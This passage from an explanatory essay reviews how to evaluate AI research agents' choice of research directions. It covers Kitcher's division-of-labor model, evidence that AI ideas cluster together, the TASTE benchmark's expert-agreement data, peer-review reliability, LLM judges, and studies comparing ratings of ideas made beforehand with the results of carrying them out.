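*IdeaTaste* uses later papers, which capture some of what short tests omit. If other researchers build on a direction, it probably opened up new options, and the record can cover many years. However, many failures go unpublished, and neglected directions leave no record. The agent will also be obsolete by the time a ten-year record exists. Evaluators can avoid the wait by testing a current agent on old questions, but the answers may be in its model's training data.

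Experts can consider every part of V(d), including benefits that may take decades to appear. Their opinion is still a forecast, and it may reflect the shared preferences of their field. Jaffe and Sherburn mention the benchmark *TASTE*, which compares models' judgments with expert preferences before anyone knows the outcomes and so at least avoids outcome bias. Experts are probably least reliable about directions unlike anything they have seen, but expert opinion is the only substitute that estimates the long-term value of a direction nobody has pursued.

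### When the best direction depends on everyone else

A direction's value can also depend on how many others are pursuing it, though the discussion so far has treated that value as fixed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess at structures and build models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it. But only model building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

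Kitcher assumes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. In one version, it rises quickly at first and then levels off:

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of workers, p is the chance of success with unlimited labor, and k is how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If there are N workers and at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to assign to the first method is:

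n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose that p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, and that k is 0.05 for both. A chemist working alone is twice as likely to succeed with crystallography, and a group of ten should all use it. With 100 chemists, the best split is 57 to 43, which gives them an 83% chance of finding the structure, compared with 60% if they all use crystallography. If 99 chemists already use crystallography, a hundredth who joins them raises the chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points, while one who builds models raises it by about 1.5 points.

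Kitcher uses continental drift as a historical example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than everyone giving up, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence he had.

Human scientists may spread out without anyone planning it. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Crowded methods then become less attractive. With the numbers above, prize-seekers would settle at 72 to 28, which still gives an 81% chance of success. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) makes the related argument that science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first because this allocates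 resources among research programs to society's benefit.

Copies of one AI model don't compete for prizes unless someone sets up a competition, and with the same information and instructions they will tend to make similar choices. Parallel projects are most useful when they don't all fail together, a point also raised in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. If ten independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, but it is only 20% if the projects are so similar that they all succeed or fail together. According to *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models like Kitcher's, many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences among the researchers.

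Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. In some of those cases, everyone should work on the more promising method instead of spreading out. He acknowledges that his formulas use probabilities scientists don't know, and he defends this as an idealization. The formulas are therefore better for showing that a direction's value can depend on other people's choices than for deciding how a real laboratory should divide its agents.

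### Do AI agents crowd together?

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested whether AI agents explore as widely as human researchers. They gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. They used five language models and five ways of organizing the work, from a single prompt to a tournament between competing hypotheses. The agents produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, including pancreatic cancer and offshore wind power. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

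Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Comparing ideas from different language models raised the figure only to 0.570, so the ideas were still closer together than the human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. About 90% of the ideas introduced a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question.

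The results for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, show why one score can't capture both individual and collective value. Its ideas resembled human papers whose citation scores were about as high as those of later human work (0.472 and 0.464). But its ideas were more alike than any other model's, with an average distance of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. One would expect this pattern from an agent that keeps making the same reasonable choices. However, the citation measure is weak evidence of quality. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, the scores of a paper's neighbors correlated at only 0.155 with the paper's own score.

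The comparison with later human papers is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Each agent had to start from all five papers, while a human paper qualified by citing just one of them, perhaps in passing. So human papers would probably be further away even if their authors were no more adventurous. GPT-5.4 accounted for only about 1% of the runs, and the other four models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The distances don't measure how much of the extra variety in human research is useful.

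Kanke's results suggest that crowding isn't limited to small models. One paper in *rTaste* described a faster way for a language model to generate text, with an argument in the appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models each worked on it once as a single researcher and once as a team, and all eight attempts listed the same check of that argument first. The check may be an excellent first experiment for one agent, but seven more copies would add little. This happened on one paper, so it doesn't show how common such overlap is.

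### Scoring a choice against stated aims and a portfolio

There can still be better and worse choices if the evaluator states what the research is for and what everyone else is doing. Let A be the aims and P the portfolio, meaning the directions that others are already pursuing. Regret then becomes:

regret = max V(d | A, P) − V(chosen | A, P)

In the example with 100 chemists, crystallography has zero regret for a chemist who works alone, and model building has zero regret for the hundredth chemist when the other 99 use crystallography. Both answers are objective once the aim and the portfolio are fixed. An evaluator could test for this kind of judgment by offering an agent the same options twice, first with nobody else at work and then with one direction already crowded, and checking whether the agent changes its answer in the cases where it should.

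When many copies can't communicate, the best rule may be to choose at random. If each of 100 copies picks crystallography with 57% probability, they will divide up well enough to keep roughly the same 83% chance of success. But on a forced-choice test that counts crystallography as the right answer, a model following this rule would average only 57%, while a model whose copies all chose crystallography would score 100% despite having only a 60% chance of success. If a laboratory plans to run many copies, its evaluators should therefore score the whole set of choices, including how much they overlap.

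This approach depends on information evaluators often lack. Companies may keep their research plans secret, and researchers disagree about how much a quick result is worth relative to deeper understanding. Fixing the aims in advance also leaves out an agent's ability to choose worthwhile aims, which many people would count as part of research judgment. Even with the aims and portfolio settled, evaluators have to estimate the value of directions nobody tried.

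## Do experts agree on which research is better?

Evaluators often leave that estimate to experts, which helps only if experts tend to agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to check this to build *TASTE*, Anthropic's benchmark of how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark scores a model by how often it picks the proposal that an experienced safety researcher prefers. If researchers' preferences differed at random, the scores would not measure judgment.

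### How *TASTE* works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for research fellowships. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own and kept 45 in total. The same model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly automated, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

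Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and reporting their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Researchers in the same pair may agree only because one persuaded the other.

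The table shows how often the researchers in the other pair preferred the same proposal, by the confidence of the first researcher.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experts agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and strong-confidence judgments made before discussion agreed only 59% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only for strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, where it reached 68%. That figure comes from just 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the partners learned something by talking.

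For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They also compared proposals written for different questions, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. In the 85 pairs where the other researchers' scores weren't tied, those scores matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time.

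That estimate is fairly rough. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the check compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement when they used only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. They also had to drop many pairs because of the cap, and agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with three people.

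### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two raters each pick it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each rater is right about 62% of the time, 68% implies 80%, and 77% implies 87%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because the raters disagree whenever only one of them is wrong.

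Expert researchers reproduce another researcher's label an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues describe this as the experts' accuracy, but the labels themselves may be wrong. If they are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark.

The formula also treats the two raters as equals, but the label came from a researcher with strong confidence, while the researchers who checked it could have any level of confidence. If the checkers had been right only 62% of the time, they would have matched even perfect labels 62% of the time, but they matched the actual labels 77% of the time. So either the final pairs were easier than most for everyone, or the researchers made some of the same mistakes.

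Raters who make the same mistakes can agree often even if they are no more accurate than chance. Suppose that two raters have no idea which proposals are better, but both like a fashionable technique that has nothing to do with quality. In 54% of pairs, exactly one proposal uses it, and both raters choose that one. In the other 46%, they guess, and agree half the time. Overall, they agree on 77% of pairs, the same as in *TASTE*, but they are right on only 50%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would be consistent but wrong because both accept papers according to how many references they contain.

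*TASTE* can't rule this out because all ten researchers came through two organizations, the MATS fellowship and the research center Constellation, and read the same scoring guide.

Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these errors. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Disagreements in the last group may have no single right answer, in which case p has no meaning.

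### Conference committees

Human peer review is a useful comparison because researchers have had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, did this with 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, and the committees disagreed on 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

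Because most papers are rejected, these percentages don't show how unstable the list of accepted papers is. In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the papers on which committees had split, the reviewers said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they said that the other committee had been right.

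Cortes and Lawrence corrected the 2014 scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient. Half of the remaining variation came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Two reviewers' scores would then correlate at about 0.5. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two reviewers would put two randomly chosen papers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. (Whether the scores predict a paper's later success is a separate question.)

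That is well above the 53% in *TASTE* before discussion. One likely reason is that readers can see the results in a finished paper but have to guess them from a proposal. The *TASTE* proposals had also survived several rounds of selection, so they probably differed less in quality than the papers submitted to a conference.

### Grant reviewers

Grant applications are closer to the proposals in *TASTE*, since nobody has done the research yet. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of an application, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. One reason was that reviewers turned weaknesses into scores in different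 ways, though each did so consistently, according to a university news report, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018).

This study tested whether reviewers could tell excellent applications from good ones, so they may still be able to recognize bad ones. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had eventually funded every application in the study, some at once and others after revision. Other funders have found more agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites correlations between reviewers' ratings, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and from 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement for a European fellowship scheme.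 But that scheme attracted strong applications, and when most scores are high, they will be close together even if reviewers disagree about which application is best.

An earlier analysis by the same research group shows why *TASTE* had to compare researchers across pairs. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was -0.05 between them, so one panel's consensus did not predict another's. In *TASTE*, discussion did improve agreement with outsiders, but only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence.

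Choosing reviewers more carefully might do little to reduce disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They studied factors including reviewers' experience and expertise, and found that most of the factors linked to agreement had small effects.

### What filtering leaves out

Filtering out the pairs on which experts disagree is reasonable. A label that other experts reproduce only 53% of the time contains very little information, and no model could do well against it except by luck. But the filter in *TASTE* removes most of the data. Of the 353 post-discussion comparisons between proposals written for the same question, 65 came from a researcher with strong confidence, and only 19 of those also had the required two-point gap.

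On the researchers' scale, a 3 is an idea at the level of a research fellow, and a 5 is one that a full-time, experienced safety researcher might propose. Because the scores in each pair differ by at least two points, every pair includes a proposal that the labeling researcher scored 3 or lower. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can choose between a 4 and a 5, although a laboratory with plenty of decent proposals has to make that choice.

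A benchmark made up of obvious pairs can hide differences between agents. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are obvious and the rest are hard. One agent is right on 95% of the obvious pairs and 75% of the hard ones. Another does equally well on the obvious pairs but guesses on the hard ones. Over all pairs, the first agent is right 79% of the time and the second 59%, but both score 95% on the benchmark.

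In peer review, experts seem to agree more about which work is weak than about which is best. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that difference is due to chance, because when few applications pass a strict threshold, even random decisions will agree on most rejections. The pattern remains in the NeurIPS data after accounting for chance. The two 2021 committees disagreed 35% less often than random committees would have, but the improvement over chance was only 8% for the few papers they chose for talks or other special attention. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, and three papers were on both lists.

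Evaluators could keep the hard pairs if they collected more ratings for each. If every rater were right 62% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote of 21 raters would be right about 87% of the time, which is the accuracy the formula gives for the filtered labels. Collecting that many ratings would be expensive and wouldn't remove errors that the raters share. A cheaper option is to report scores for clear and disputed pairs separately, so that nobody mistakes success on the clear pairs for skill at close decisions.

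### How models score on *TASTE*

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, and the average was 52%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest scorer would get about 60% on average. The top score is therefore weak evidence that even the best model shares the researchers' judgment.

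Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. After they removed the four most frequent proposals, it scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs, where the researchers' own agreement was about 70%.

The wording of the task seems to lower some scores on *TASTE* regardless of how well a model judges research. The scoring guide told raters to ignore how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but models often judged by this anyway when both proposals had the same question. Fable 5 got 69% of the pairs with different questions right, but only 31% of those with a shared question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the shared-question pairs, though there were only 18 of these.

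### Were ten minutes enough?

When the benchmark came out, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. The reader pointed out that the models wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. Another reader complained that the researchers could talk to one another while the models couldn't.

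One of the benchmark's creators accepted part of the second complaint. He replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. He thought giving a model more time to reason was a better test than staging a discussion between models. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, but it was the only model to do so in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

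The objection about the researchers' time is harder to answer, and Baig and colleagues partly concede it. In a separate trial with longer proposals and no discussion, agreement was only about 50%, and they concluded that reviewers would have needed more time. They had also once entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for fellowship projects without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to real quality and partly to the limits of quick review.

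More time would probably reduce misreadings and help researchers find earlier work, but it would do less to reduce differences in what they value. *TASTE* is therefore better evidence about researchers' first impressions than about the judgment they would reach after a week reading the literature, and that later judgment is closer to what a laboratory needs.

### Can automated judges stand in for experts?

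Expert time is expensive, so many evaluators use language models as judges instead. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The study gave 14 language models and ten agent set-ups the titles and abstracts of the papers that a published computer-science paper cited, and asked each for a new research proposal. Then 105 researchers compared pairs of proposals over 6,000 times, without knowing which system wrote them. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in.

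When several researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, not much more often than the researchers in *TASTE* did before discussion. Krippendorff's alpha for the same judgments was 0.61, which would normally mean fairly good agreement. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though how ties were counted may explain some of the difference.

The 14 automated judges matched the experts' preferences on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges can't reliably replace experts. The judges did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. But the experts also agreed least on feasibility, at 53.8%, so noisy labels may account for some of the judges' poor results.

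The automated judges matched the experts more often than the experts matched one another, which is odd. If experts agree 56.8% of the time and make independent mistakes, each is right about 68% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match them only that often, yet the best automated judge did better. The expert-expert and judge-expert agreement rates may not be fully comparable, since they cover different sets of comparisons. The other possibility is that judges and experts respond to some of the same features of a proposal, whether or not those features make the research better.

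Length is one possible explanation. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 56% of the time and automated judges 59%. These effects are too small to explain everything, but detail seems to matter more generally. Of the four specific qualities that experts judged, specificity was most closely aligned with overall quality. Ratings for overall quality and the four specific qualities all correlated above 0.95 across systems. Because the same expert gave all five verdicts on a pair, these correlations could easily be a halo effect.

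Although individual votes were noisy, the ranking of systems was very stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly recalculated it using a random half of the researchers, it correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average. Averaging thousands of votes can cancel out individual researchers' quirks, but it can't remove a preference that most of them share. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the ranking for length, it correlated with the original at 0.84.

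## Do ratings made beforehand predict how the work turns out?

A preference for one research proposal over another is a forecast until someone does the research, even if experts widely share it. Three Stanford researchers tested such forecasts in two studies. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected blind ratings of research ideas written by people and by a language model. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had other researchers carry out 43 of those ideas and collected blind ratings of the results.

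### The same ideas, rated twice

For the rating study, 49 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) each proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy, and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it. Most (37) thought of the idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so these were probably not their best. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its origin.

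In 298 reviews, 79 researchers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ideas (5.64 and 4.84 out of 10), a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 and 5.13) and overall quality (4.85 and 4.68), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

For the execution study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea on one of those topics. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each researcher wrote a short paper. Those with human ideas worked for an average of 112.6 hours, and those with AI ideas worked for 93.7 hours. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares the average ratings of the same 19 human and 24 AI ideas before and after execution.

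| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. For effectiveness, the extra fall was about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual reviews. The human ideas finished ahead on every rating, but none of these final differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Some were significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. The studies are therefore fairly clear evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence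 that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be luck. The 24 AI ideas in the execution study had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the rating study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If the AI ideas happened to get generous reviewers the first time, their scores would have fallen the second time whatever the experiments showed. Starting from the averages for the whole rating study, effectiveness scores would still have fallen much more for AI ideas than for human ideas, by 1.0 to 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

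The people carrying out the projects could also have affected the results, since they spent 17% less time on the AI ideas. But reviewers scored the AI and human projects nearly equally on code quality and on how closely they followed the original idea. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with a cheaper automated one. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

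### Wrong, or about a different quality?

Many of the first effectiveness ratings were wrong. Reviewers of the proposals predicted whether each method would beat existing ones, and reviewers of the papers could see whether it had. On average, the predictions were almost exactly right for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas.

Even where the average prediction was accurate, the early ratings of individual ideas correlated only weakly with the later ones. Predicted effectiveness correlated with the later rating at 0.02 among the human ideas and 0.17 among the AI ideas. For overall quality, the correlations were 0.16 and -0.09. These figures are very imprecise, because with 24 ideas a correlation of -0.09 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.48 to 0.32. Unreliable ratings also lower the observed correlation. If the early ratings had a reliability of 0.3 and the later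 ones 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.19. The early ratings may therefore contain some information, but they would be a poor basis for choosing between two of these proposals.

The excitement and overall ratings seem to have changed meaning between the two studies. Many of the first reviewers judged how good a project would be if it worked. One thought a proposal would merit acceptance at any conference, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Such a rating reflects the value of success but not its probability, so the reviewer isn't necessarily wrong if the experiment fails. In the rating study, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers of the finished papers paid much more attention to measured performance and weaknesses in the experiments, such as missing comparisons with other methods.

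The change in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, while the human ideas lost nothing. Perhaps reviewers could see more easily from a working version that an elaborately described method was familiar. Or they may have marked down everything about a project with disappointing results, as Baron and Hershey's students marked down decisions that turned out badly. To separate these explanations, evaluators could ask one group of reviewers to rate the novelty of the finished method without seeing its results.

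### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Running 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of work. Testing predictions against published papers takes less work, because the papers already contain the results of many methods. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built pairs of competing ideas from such papers. They took both ideas in a pair from comparisons in the same paper, so that differences between laboratories wouldn't affect the result. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as better. A language model summarized the ideas without their results, and students corrected the 1,585 test pairs over four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

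Twenty-five NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a paper search tool. This system was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs, or 64.4%. The difference of seven pairs could be due to chance, but the system was also right on 77.0% of the full test set.

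The experts matched their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. They were therefore probably guessing on many pairs rather than sharing a mistaken theory.

The system had a harder test than the experts because it saw each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and got credit only if it picked the better idea both times. A model that answers at random would score 25%, while one with a consistent but uninformed preference would score 50%. The untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. Some of its errors may have come from the order of the ideas rather than a lack of knowledge.

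A model can also appear to predict results that it has already read. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts, such as favoring complicated methods. They tested 289 shortcuts suggested by a language model. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the shortcut pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the worse one. The system seems to benefit from some superficial patterns without depending on them entirely.

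The cleanest check used unpublished projects from the Stanford execution study. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and the system correctly picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%. A rule that always picked the new idea, or always picked the existing method, could also have done well if that side won most of the pairs.

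*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. The study took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks and used the same rule of asking twice. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The trained model scored about 85% on pairs with a wide gap between the two results and 71% on the closest pairs.

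Much of this skill was specific to the field. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so the advantage from training disappeared. A variant that Mule and colleagues had trained to explain its answers scored 67.5% on a test set from Wen's group, which is evidence of some transfer. But that variant sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods tend to score higher, so favoring the newer idea is a sensible strategy on a forecasting test, but it would be of little use to a laboratory choosing among ideas that its agents proposed on the same day.

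### Judges that approve too much

A laboratory may also have to decide whether a single proposal is worth running, without a rival for comparison. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this task with 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The models had to judge soundness, meaning whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The benchmark used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers and included only papers with clearly high or low scores.

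Under ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. The strict instructions made the models less willing to approve proposals but no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Weighting the two groups equally, average accuracy was 58.9% under the ordinary instructions and 58.2% under the strict ones.

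The averages combine very different results from individual models. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from about 63% to 69%. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 could recognize glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that didn't fit the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had much more trouble with the subtler problems in real submissions. Newer models may do better, but any model's approval rate is weak evidence of its judgment unless an evaluator also knows how often it approves bad proposals. Asking a model to choose between two proposals avoids the bias toward approval, because it can't approve both.

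The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

These extra judgments also provide another comparison of early and late ratings. The error rates that Ho and colleagues report imply that the researchers agreed with the conference reviewers on about 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. This is much higher than in the Stanford studies, probably in part because both groups answered the same narrow question. The finished papers may also have described their experiments in light of what worked, so that the proposals extracted from them weren't quite what a reader would have seen beforehand.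 Choosing papers with clearly high or low scores also made agreement easier.

### How selection changes a correlation

Leaving out the middle of a range usually makes a correlation look stronger, and leaving out one end usually makes it look weaker. The second effect is called *range restriction*. Suppose that reviewers rate ten proposals from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and that someone carries out all ten and ranks the results in the same way:

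| Rating beforehand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the result | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten proposals, the correlation between the reviewers' ratings and the outcomes is 0.90. If a funder pays for only the top four, the correlation among those four is zero. An analyst who saw only the funded projects would conclude that the reviewers could not tell good proposals from bad ones, although they had separated them almost perfectly.

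For large groups with roughly bell-shaped scores and a linear relationship, the effect of selecting on the rating is:

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here u is the spread of ratings in the selected group divided by the spread in the whole group. If the true correlation is 0.50 and a funder selects only the top-rated fifth, u is about 0.47 and the correlation falls to 0.26. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters would raise the correlation to about 0.62, so the 0.54 reported in *SoundnessBench* is probably too high for ordinary proposals.

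### Papers and grants years later

Studies of human peer review have followed work for much longer than any study of AI ideas. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. They found no correlation among accepted papers. They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

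Range restriction could produce some of this pattern. If a conference accepts the top quarter of papers and the true correlation is 0.50, the expected correlation is about 0.27 among accepted papers and 0.39 among rejected ones. Range restriction would not normally eliminate the correlation among accepted papers, so reviewers may also have found it harder to distinguish between strong papers. Acceptance can bring a paper more readers, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

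The same problem arises in a dispute over NIH review scores. Li and Agha (2015) analyzed more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that better review scores were associated with more productive research. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles and found that the scores poorly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. *Research Funding*, an essay in favor of a partial lottery, describes the differences in typical productivity within this range as trivial. It also cites two smaller NIH studies with similar results, one of more than 400 grant renewals and one of 1,492 applications.

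Both sides can be right. Fang and colleagues left out the grants with the worst scores, which almost inevitably weakened the correlation, so their result doesn't show that reviewers can't recognize a bad application. But their restriction matches the decision the NIH has to make, because an agency that can fund only a small share of applications needs to distinguish between very good ones. A correlation that depends on the weaker grants is little help with that. Even the full set left out the applications that the NIH rejected, so neither analysis measures how well reviewers judge all the applications they receive.

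A laboratory that tests only its agents' highest-rated proposals will have the same difficulty, which is another reason to test some lower-rated ones too.

### Early ratings and later results as indicators of one trait

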